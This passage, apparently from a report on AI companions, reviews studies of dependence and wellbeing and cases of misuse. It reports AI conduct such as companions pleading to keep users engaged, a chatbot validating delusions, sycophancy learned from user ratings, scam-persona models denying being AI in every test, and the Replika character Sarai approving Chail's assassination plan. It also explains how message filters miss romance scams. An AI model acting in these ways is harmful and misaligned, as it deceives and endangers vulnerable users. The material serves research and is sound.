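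Dependence on a companion would be wrong if it involved exploitation or abandonment. Exploitation occurs when whoever controls the companion uses the user's need to get something the user would refuse if they understood what was happening. Abandonment occurs when a company encourages people to rely on it and then leaves without taking reasonable care of those who did. Neither requires malice. For example, a company that sees in its own data that its companion's pleading keeps lonely people online, and does nothing, is exploiting them even if nobody planned the pleading.

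The test of exploitation has to be what people would accept on reflection, because in the moment they often want things they would rather not want. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. Researchers have begun to discuss this problem as *socioaffective alignment*, which concerns how an AI should behave in a relationship that shapes what the user wants. The test has limits, since nobody can directly check what a user would accept on reflection, and a company that claimed to know could justify almost any interference. It is easier to apply to particular practices. For example, few people would agree in advance to let a companion make them feel guilty for going to bed.

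By this standard, the widower's two years of evening conversations are not wrong, even if he would be miserable without them. They would become wrong if the companion pleaded with him whenever his daughter rang, or if the company raised his price because its records showed he could no longer do without the companion. The company's bankruptcy would wrong him only if the company had told him to rely on the companion and then made no provision for closing.

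## What studies find about companion use and wellbeing

Dependence on an AI companion can be bad for someone even when it involves no exploitation or abandonment. A widower who talks to a companion each evening might sleep better, or he might gradually stop calling his daughter. Researchers have looked for such effects by reading users' conversations, running trials of about a month, and surveying people who already have companions.

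### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish how people use a companion from what happens to them as a result. *Emotional reliance* means turning to an AI for comfort and help with one's feelings, and it isn't harmful in itself. It becomes *emotional overreliance* when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. *Relational harm* is any damage the relationship causes.

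A student who tells her companion about bad days relies on it. If she can't decide whether to apologise to a friend without asking the companion, she overrelies on it. If she stops seeing the friend because the companion is easier company, and the friendship ends, she has suffered relational harm. Harm can also happen without overreliance, for example when a cruel reply upsets someone who rarely uses the app.

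The researchers applied these definitions to conversations that Replika and Character.AI users had donated to an earlier study. Of the 303 adults in that study, 167 agreed to share their data. Excluding screenshots and pure storytelling left 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each conversation, looking for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 types of harm, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported.

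One study of 114 conversations found at least one overreliance behaviour in 72 of them (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Five conversations contained 61% of all the turns that showed overreliance behaviours. The study found observable harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure is the share of conversations with a possible warning sign, and the share of users who rely too much on a companion could be far lower. Some of the behaviours counted are mild. The most common, found in 58 of the 72 conversations, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking a character about its life as a spy. Behaviours closer to the definition of overreliance were rare. In five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to other people. The annotators found compulsive return to the companion in only one, though this is hard to detect from a transcript.

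Most of the harms were negative emotions. One man was hurt when he told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful and it responded by asking his name. Another user felt sad that she was confiding in an AI because she had nobody else. Replika clearly caused the first upset, but in the second case the AI may only have reminded the user of a loneliness she already had. Dependence is also counted as both an overreliance behaviour and a harm, so the two categories overlap partly by definition.

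Neither percentage is a rate for companion users in general, because people choose whether to donate their conversations. Those with the most troubling conversations may be too embarrassed to share them, while devoted users may be especially keen to, so the bias could run in either direction. Even if the 114 conversations were a random sample, finding harm in 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 18%. The conversations also provide little information about change over time, because the median history covered only a tenth of a day among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates.

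### Month-long trials

In a randomised trial, researchers decide who talks to which chatbot, so differences between the groups can't come from lonely people choosing one version over another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which employed four of the authors. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial, the only one of the three with a group that used no chatbot.

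| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; open-ended, personal or non-personal topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Five levels of warmth; emotional or political topics; with or without memory of earlier chats |
| Trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | 21 days | Daily chats with an AI companion or daily word games |

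In the ChatGPT trial, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no chatbot-free group, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

At equal daily use, people who talked to the engaging voice finished the month a little less lonely than people who typed (a coefficient of −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). This counts against the view that a more humanlike product always creates more dependence.

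However, adjusting for daily use weakens the comparison between voice and text. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. Holding time constant therefore compares people who were unusually keen to use text with typical voice users, and the groups are no longer random. The advantage of voice also shrank among people who used it for longer each day.

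People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, with coefficients of 0.03, −0.05 and 0.10. The trial was randomised, but this result is a correlation because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't account for changes during the trial, such as a breakup that leads someone to talk to ChatGPT more. There were also no very heavy users in the trial, with average use at 5.32 minutes a day and the highest under 28.

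Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. They used a *steering vector*, which, like the assistant axis of Lu and colleagues, is a direction in a model's activations. Moving along it makes the model joke, claim feelings and take an interest in the user. For each activation *h*, the software substituted

*h* + *λv*,

where *v* is the vector and *λ* sets its strength. At *λ* = 1 the model, Llama 3.1 70B, was extremely friendly, at −1 it was cold, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

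Warmer versions increased attachment. People who had a warm version scored 6.0 points higher, out of 100, on sadness when conversations ended than people who had a cold one, 10.3 points higher on feeling understood, and 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. These effects peaked at a warmth setting of *λ* = 0.5, because the friendliest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28, which suggests that ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

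People found the warm versions less appealing over time, even as they became sadder to part from them. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Psychologists distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it, since people with an addiction can crave something they no longer enjoy. About 23% of participants showed a mild version of this pattern, becoming sadder to part from the chatbot as their ratings of it fell.

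To express how much warmth added to this pattern, the researchers calculated a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must use a warm version for one more person to show it:

number needed to harm = 1 / (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *p*₁ is the share who show the pattern with a warm version and *p*₀ the share who show it with a cold one. The answer was 23, which implies a difference of about 4 percentage points. For people who also discussed emotional topics, it was 11, or about 9 points.

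"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, which comes from trends in people's ratings rather than a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access to the chatbot, and people can be sad to end any pleasant routine. The first result is also borderline, since the researchers tested only for an increase and got a *p*-value of 0.025, or about 0.05 in the more usual test for a change in either direction.

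The trial's evidence on wellbeing is stronger. After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who used the warm and cold versions of the chatbot (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference for loneliness and social connection combined was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a month of brief chats with the warm version is unlikely to have had a much different average effect from a month with the cold one. Whether the chatbot remembered past chats made no difference to either measure.

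The topic of conversation mattered slightly. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had only a single conversation. The group that discussed emotions did about as well as these people, and the group that discussed politics did better, so emotional conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation studies.

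In the trial that compared a companion with word games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against the claim that companions are inherently addictive, but the trial was small. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and would usually miss a difference of 0.1.

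*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness or help people feel heard. They include work by De Freitas and colleagues, which the paper groups with short-term experiments and field studies. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the month-long trials. Kirk and colleagues also found that warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, and that the improvement shrank over the month. A companion could relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over a month.

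### People who already use companions

Surveys can include people who have used a companion for years, whereas trials so far have not. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among people who used the companion intensively or told it more about themselves.

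More intensive use in general, however, was associated with *higher* wellbeing (coefficient 0.27). The measure of intensity partly reflects pride in using chatbots, so cheerful people may have answered both sets of questions cheerfully. When the researchers analysed chat histories from 237 participants, the positive association disappeared, but the negative association with companionship remained.

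A survey of Character.AI users found that people with fewer close relationships were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. If companions made up for missing friends, the difference in wellbeing between people with small and large social networks should be smaller among those who used chatbots for companionship. The researchers found no sign of this. But they surveyed everyone only once, and they acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

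For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the size of this indirect link:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

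By this route, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive would have wellbeing only 0.02 standard deviations lower. Use at the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later.

The researchers plausibly interpret the link as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. However, the first survey did not measure time with other people. The second measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so its results fit equally well with unhappy people staying at home and then talking to a chatbot. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Those who returned had lower wellbeing at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

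Selection alone could produce a link between heavy use and loneliness. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and a companion app has no effect on anyone. Lonely people have more reason to use it, so 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 5% of everyone else.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 140 | 760 | 16% |

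Suppose heavy users of a companion app are nearly four times as likely to be lonely as others, even though the app has no effect on loneliness. If the app had instead cured the loneliness of ten heavy users, half of the heavy users would still be lonely, and a survey would make a helpful app look harmful.

The selection of lonely people into companion use can be very strong. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study of students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, in which 90% of the users were lonely, a much higher share than in comparable student populations. Measuring loneliness before people start using a companion reduces this selection bias, but it doesn't account for people who become lonely later and then increase their use.

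### Why the results disagree

Some studies seem to contradict each other because they make different comparisons. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations led to slightly less emotional dependence on ChatGPT, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points out of 100. Fang's team compared personal conversations with ones where people chose the topic and could still talk about their feelings. Kirk's team compared emotional conversations with debates about UK policy. The measures also differed, since Kirk's "reliance" included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people have more occasion to do after discussing a personal problem than after debating policy.

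The two larger trials used ChatGPT and a modified Llama model under supervision, rather than an app marketed for romance. Replika and Character.AI did much worse than most general assistants in Liao and colleagues' crisis tests, so a reassuring result for ChatGPT may not apply to them.

A month of five-minute chats is also unlikely to make anyone lose a friend. If companions displace human company, it probably happens through many small decisions by users, such as staying in on a Friday or not replying to a message. Half of the Character.AI users in the first survey for *Living with AI Companions* had used the platform for more than a year.

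Studies that identify companion users by asking people their main reason for using chatbots will miss many of them. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship, although the boundary between companionship and role-play is unclear.

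A small average effect can also include serious harm to a minority. The wellbeing result from Kirk and colleagues is consistent with an average loss of up to 0.05 standard deviations. If 4% of users each lost one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.04, which is within that range. The trial therefore makes a large effect on most people unlikely, but it does not rule out serious harm to 4% of users.

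*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes that companions intensify the emotional states people already have. This could explain why the same system can lead to good, neutral or bad outcomes for different users. Thirty interviews can't test this idea, and they may make it look truer than it is, because how things turned out may affect how people remember their earlier emotional state. A trial could test it by measuring people's emotional state before they start using a companion and checking whether it predicts who benefits.

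### Distorted beliefs and delusions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for rare cases of what they call *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, Claude's maker. The team used an automated tool that analyses conversations without showing researchers the users' messages. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to text a romantic interest, apparently sent its words almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next message.

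In conversations with a general assistant, the most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures cover all uses of the assistant, including coding, so they are not rates for companion use. Like OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show heightened attachment, they describe messages and don't measure what happened to the people who wrote them.

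Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage these conversations. OpenAI partly blames this kind of training for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, since the people giving feedback may have changed as well as the model.

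In some conversations relevant to delusions, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution and users' claims to grand spiritual identities, with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED". The researchers also found signs that some users had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude validated.

There is good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief, but only weak evidence that chatbots cause psychotic illness. Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations without medical histories, so they couldn't tell whether a user had held the belief for years. They cite reports by Østergaard and colleagues that link long AI conversations to delusional beliefs and real-world harm, but call such reports anecdotal. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania can't establish the cause either, because some of those users would be ill without ChatGPT. To find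 out whether heavy use causes new illness, researchers would need to follow heavy users and similar non-users over time and have clinicians assess both groups.

Reinforcing delusions could still seriously harm someone who is already ill. A man who suspects his neighbours are spying on him needs somebody to question the idea, and a companion that agrees with him every night makes it harder for his family to do that.

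In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used a warm chatbot for a month believed more strongly that AI systems are really conscious than those who used a cold one, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect. Believing that an AI is conscious isn't a delusion, but the result shows that a companion's manner can influence what people think they are talking to.

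### Adolescents

Much of the public concern is about teenagers, for whom the evidence is weakest. Kirk's trial, the Character.AI surveys and Nguyen's conversations involved only adults, and the average participant in the ChatGPT trial was almost 40. Findings about adults may not apply to 14-year-olds, who are still learning how to make and keep friends.

Most data on teenagers measure how many use companions. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Pew found that only 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation, so the two surveys probably counted very different things. Neither figure measures whether the teenagers were better or worse off.

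Evidence of harm comes mainly from individual accounts and lawsuits. Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that he withdrew from offline activities as he became attached to his chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues cite research documenting disrupted schoolwork and sleep, along with withdrawal and relapse, which are signs of addiction. These accounts justify caution because they describe serious harm and a plausible way for it to happen. They can't show how common such harm is, or how many isolated teenagers found a companion helpful.

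In the ChatGPT trial, older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent. Fang and colleagues treat this as an exploratory result, and it applies only to the ages they studied. It suggests that younger users may not always be more at risk, because age may affect risk in more than one way. For example, a teenager may be more impressionable than a retired person but also see friends at school every day.

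A trial that assigned lonely children to an affectionate chatbot would be hard to justify. Researchers could more safely study changes that companies have already made, such as Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chats for Americans under 18. They could compare teenagers who lost access with similar teenagers who had never used the app. They would have to follow both groups for months, because distress in the first weeks might come from losing the companion rather than from having used it.

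## Criminal and military misuse

Criminals and armed forces may try to exploit companion relationships, which research on wellbeing mostly treats as a matter between a user and a company. *Misuse* means deliberately using or hijacking a system to harm others, and it can involve an AI companion in three ways.

- *Deployment against a victim.* An offender sets up a humanlike chatbot to befriend someone and then rob or blackmail them.
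- *Hijacking.* An outsider steals what a user has told a companion, or takes control of the companion itself.
- *Support for a user's crime.* A user plans to hurt someone, and the user's own companion helps or encourages them.

Different people can prevent each kind of misuse. When an offender uses a chatbot to deceive someone, the victim may not know that an AI is involved, so a warning inside a companion app won't reach them. A companion's maker can do a lot to prevent hijacking by protecting or deleting what users confide. When a companion encourages its user to commit a crime, the victim may never have used the product, and the maker may be the only one besides the user who could notice.

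### Romance fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of AI's part in these scams, draws on interviews with 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them forced by traffickers to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. Junior workers find targets and win their trust, then senior staff take over to ask for money.

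According to the paper's abstract, 87% of scam labour is conversational work that a language model could readily take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Insiders elsewhere described the same handover from junior to senior staff, but the proportions there may differ.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to talk to several victims at once. Fully automated romance fraud was still a prediction when the interviews ended in 2025. Nobody described a scam in which AI did all the trust-building, and insiders said this was because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

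The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $672 million from confidence and romance fraud in 2024, and $6.57 billion from investment fraud. These figures don't show how much of the loss involved AI. Romance-baiting can fall under either category, since the scammer builds a relationship with the victim and then persuades them to invest. Many victims never report the fraud, so the true losses are probably higher.

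### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to all the volunteers afterwards.

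Among the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the person recommended. They also trusted the AI more on a combined score from three questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and less clear for reliability (*p* = 0.076).

The difference in installations looks large, but 46% and 18% of 22 people are only ten people and four. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many volunteers installed just one of the apps. If all four who followed the person's advice also followed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the person's. The probability of a split that one-sided, in either direction, is

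2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03.

If nobody installed both apps, the split is ten to four, and the probability of a split at least that uneven rises to about 0.18.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular work. The researchers acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably have done better. The AI recommended a productivity app and the person recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and spending more time with it may partly explain why they trusted it more.

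The experiment is good evidence that a language model can pass as a human friend for a week, even with educated people who have some practice online, but weaker evidence that a model does this better than people can. One volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Some volunteers did become suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. Afterwards, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which partner had been the AI, although this was easier once they knew there was one.

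Like Day, the companion that Yun and colleagues built, the program had a persona, a record of earlier conversations and an agenda for the session, and it claimed to be human. A scammer therefore needs almost nothing beyond what an honest companion maker needs.

### Why filters miss friendly scams

Companies that sell access to models can try to stop such use by training a model to admit that it is an AI or by scanning its conversations for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested both methods.

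Researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a scam persona and asked each model whether it was an AI. They phrased the question five ways and asked each version 20 times, for 300 trials across the three models. No model admitted to being an AI in any trial. All three now have successors, which may behave differently.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations for each of four categories and ran them through three filters that developers can use to check messages.

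| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 flagged | OpenAI's Moderation API flagged | Google's Perspective flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting, before any request for money | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Even the 18.8% is misleading, because the filters flagged romance-baiting conversations only when they misclassified a harmless message. One filter labeled an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. The filters check messages one at a time, and individual messages in the early weeks of a romance scam are usually harmless.

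Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation instead, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This would be harder on a companion app, where customers pay for rapid intimacy. False alarms would also be a problem if scams are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 99% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 scams and flag 9,999 innocent conversations, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right. That accuracy might justify cautioning someone before they send money, but not closing their account.

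### Leaked confidences and hijacked robots

A companion must store a record of its user to remember them, and somebody else can steal that record. One trafficking victim interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that workers had to learn a target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations. Many companion users volunteer all of this, along with things they would pay to keep secret.

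In October 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had stolen a database of intimate records from Muah.AI, which offers AI girlfriends. Have I Been Pwned, a service that alerts people to data breaches, found about 1.9 million email addresses in it, along with prompts written by users. Some of these prompts described the sexual abuse of children. The breach exposed possible evidence of crime, and it also put people with merely embarrassing fantasies at risk of blackmail.

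In 2025 Cybernews, a security news site, found that the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server unprotected. The server exposed more than 43 million messages from about 400,000 users. This doesn't prove that criminals copied the messages, but if they did, securing the server wouldn't remove the risk, because users can't change what they revealed as they could change a password.

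An intruder who took over a companion could use it to message a user who already trusted it. A request for money from a companion of two years would look much less suspicious than one from a stranger. Criminals have long used stolen email accounts this way, but extending the pattern to companions is conjecture.

Researchers have shown in tests that outsiders can take over humanoid robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control, and a compromised robot could then infect others nearby. This is another way many robots could fail at once, even if they don't share a language model. An attacker might use a household robot's camera and microphones to spy on its owner, or make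 it move dangerously.

A robot can also send out information without being hacked. The security firm Alias Robotics reported in 2025 that the G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers about every five minutes without notifying its operator. This may be for an ordinary purpose such as maintenance, but for someone who keeps a robot in the bedroom, it matters who receives the data and what a government could order them to hand over.

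### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

The best-documented case of a companion encouraging its user's crime is Jaswant Singh Chail's. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, then 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had been talking for three weeks to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest account.

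Chail had the idea of killing the Queen long before he had the app. He had visited Amritsar in 2018 and was angry about the 1919 massacre there, in which British troops fired on a crowd and killed hundreds of Indians. He told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021 to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, in some cases to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for information about Christmas at Sandringham, a royal residence, and on November 9 he bought the crossbow. He also came to think of himself as a Sith, a kind of villain in *Star Wars*, and commissioned a metal mask from a forge.

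He joined Replika on December 2. Three days later he told his Replika chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On December 11 Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose. He said he would probably die. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. On December 17 he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Prosecutors told the court that Sarai had called this "very wise".

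Chail sometimes doubted the relationship. On December 18 he suggested that Sarai loved him only because it was programmed to, and Sarai answered that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it assured him that their love was real. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and Sarai said that would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. Sarai told him it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. The New Daily (2023) reports that he had told nobody else about his plan.

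At 8:06 on Christmas morning, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video saying he would kill the Queen. A few minutes later, a police officer saw him walking through the grounds and asked if he could help. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the crossbow when the officer told him to. In a police interview two months later, he said he had changed his mind while hiding because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this explanation.

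In February 2023 Chail pleaded guilty to making threats to kill, possessing an offensive weapon and committing an offence under the Treason Act of 1842, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*. That October, Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five years on licence. He ordered Chail to stay in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

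Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and they disagreed about how ill Chail had been. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had both treated him at Broadmoor, thought he was psychotic at the time of the offences. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was a lonely and depressed young man who could still tell fantasy from reality. Despite this disagreement, Brown and Blackwood were both concerned about the chatbot, Sarai. Brown thought Chail's state of mind had made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement, and Blackwood thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

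The judge, Hilliard, concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and deluded in believing he was talking to an angel through the app. Hilliard could not say exactly when the psychosis began, but thought September was the earliest likely time. Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before then, and Hilliard found that it was not itself a product of mental illness.

### Misuse, malfunction or dependence?

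Chail committed a serious crime, but he hardly used Sarai to do it. He found the weapon, the ladder and the train to Windsor himself. He wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle, which was little help in locating the Queen. Misuse is a poor description of Chail asking Sarai whether it still loved him, though the term fits people who ask a chatbot for practical help with an attack.

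Dependence explains more of Chail's behavior. He told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation, so his attachment may have made him more willing to die. But it can't explain why he chose the Queen as his target or bought a crossbow, because he had done both before he started talking to Sarai. He had also been using the app for only 23 days, much less than the years of reliance that critics of companions usually have in mind.

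Sarai's own part was closest to a malfunction, since Replika's maker was selling friendship and presumably did not intend its product to approve of an assassination. The description is imperfect because Chail seems to have wanted that approval. In Zhang and colleagues' terms for Replika's harmful replies, Sarai was mostly an enabler, because it approved of a plan Chail already had.

Sarai called Chail's purpose wise and told him he could act early, but he also credited it with the thought that made him stop. This doesn't show that the app had a working safeguard, because an affectionate character might say either "Your purpose is to live" or "we will be united in death" to a man who talks about dying, and Chail happened to remember the first.

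Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. He wrote to his sister that he didn't think much could have stopped him, but a human confidant might have told his family or the police during those three weeks. Courts hearing lawsuits that accuse chatbots of helping with shootings will also have to separate what the chatbot contributed from what the user had already decided.

### Trust as an intelligence asset

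The argument that companions could serve armies and intelligence agencies has three premises. The intimate data and trust that companions gain are useful for recruiting, coercing and influencing people. Humanoid robots can work in a home or on a battlefield. Mass production makes the robots cheaper for both uses.

The first premise is plausible because intelligence officers have long looked for debts, affairs, grievances and loneliness, and companion users describe all of these. If a defence ministry had 50,000 employees, and they used chatbots for companionship at the 4% rate Pew found among American adults, 2,000 of them would be users. A foreign intelligence service with access to their conversations might need to find only one who was in debt, angry at his manager and lonely. It could then send a human recruiter, blackmail him, or have the companion gradually encourage his grievances.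 Leaks have shown that outsiders can obtain such conversations, but the rest of this example is conjecture.

*Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the think tank RAND, considers a more extreme possibility, that someone could use AI as a weapon to cause delusions or psychotic episodes. A leading theory of how this could happen is that a vulnerable user and an agreeable model keep reinforcing each other's statements. RAND found 49 documented cases of what it calls AI-induced psychosis, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. This count doesn't show how common such cases are or whether AI caused the illness.

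According to the RAND report, as summarised in HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, most known cases of AI-induced psychosis involved people with earlier mental health conditions. Near-term scenarios would probably be limited and unlikely to affect people in key national security jobs. RAND is more concerned about targeted manipulation and about future systems that could influence high-risk individuals or groups.

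This ordering of the dangers seems right. Psychosis would be an unreliable weapon, because an attacker couldn't predict what the victim would do, and someone who has lost touch with reality would make a poor spy. Ordinary persuasion would be more useful, and language models have already been about as persuasive as people in experiments. Chail's case fits RAND's concern about high-risk individuals, although no government was involved. If a companion could strengthen a plan like his without anyone intending it, one controlled by a hostile intelligence service might do so more consistently.

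### Robots for the home and the battlefield

A robot that can climb stairs and open doors for an elderly owner has some of the skills it would need to search an enemy building. In September 2026, Baptista, a Reuters correspondent, reported on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other records showing that China's defence establishment is speeding up research into this use. The US Army has started a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities". Foundation, a San Francisco company, is developing a humanoid for armed forces called the Phantom MK-1.

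| Project | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK-1 | Two robots did supply runs and reconnaissance in Ukraine in February 2026 | Real conflict zone, support tasks only |
| US Army competition | Up to ten finalists were due to try their systems with military experts in 2026 | Testing |
| Fuxi, from the Chinese state arms maker Norinco | The company presents it as a robot for sentry duty, patrols and dangerous work | Company claim |
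| Chinese army's data system | The army budgeted about $300,000 in June 2026 to collect movement and camera data for humanoids | Research |
| Urban assault force | Chinese military researchers modelled six robots clearing a building alongside soldiers | Projection, five to ten years ahead |

Baptista found no evidence that China has given an armed humanoid to an operational unit. As of 2026, no humanoid robot had fired a weapon in a conflict, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. The German broadcaster DW found that a circulating video, which supposedly showed an exercise with Chinese robot soldiers, was made with AI.

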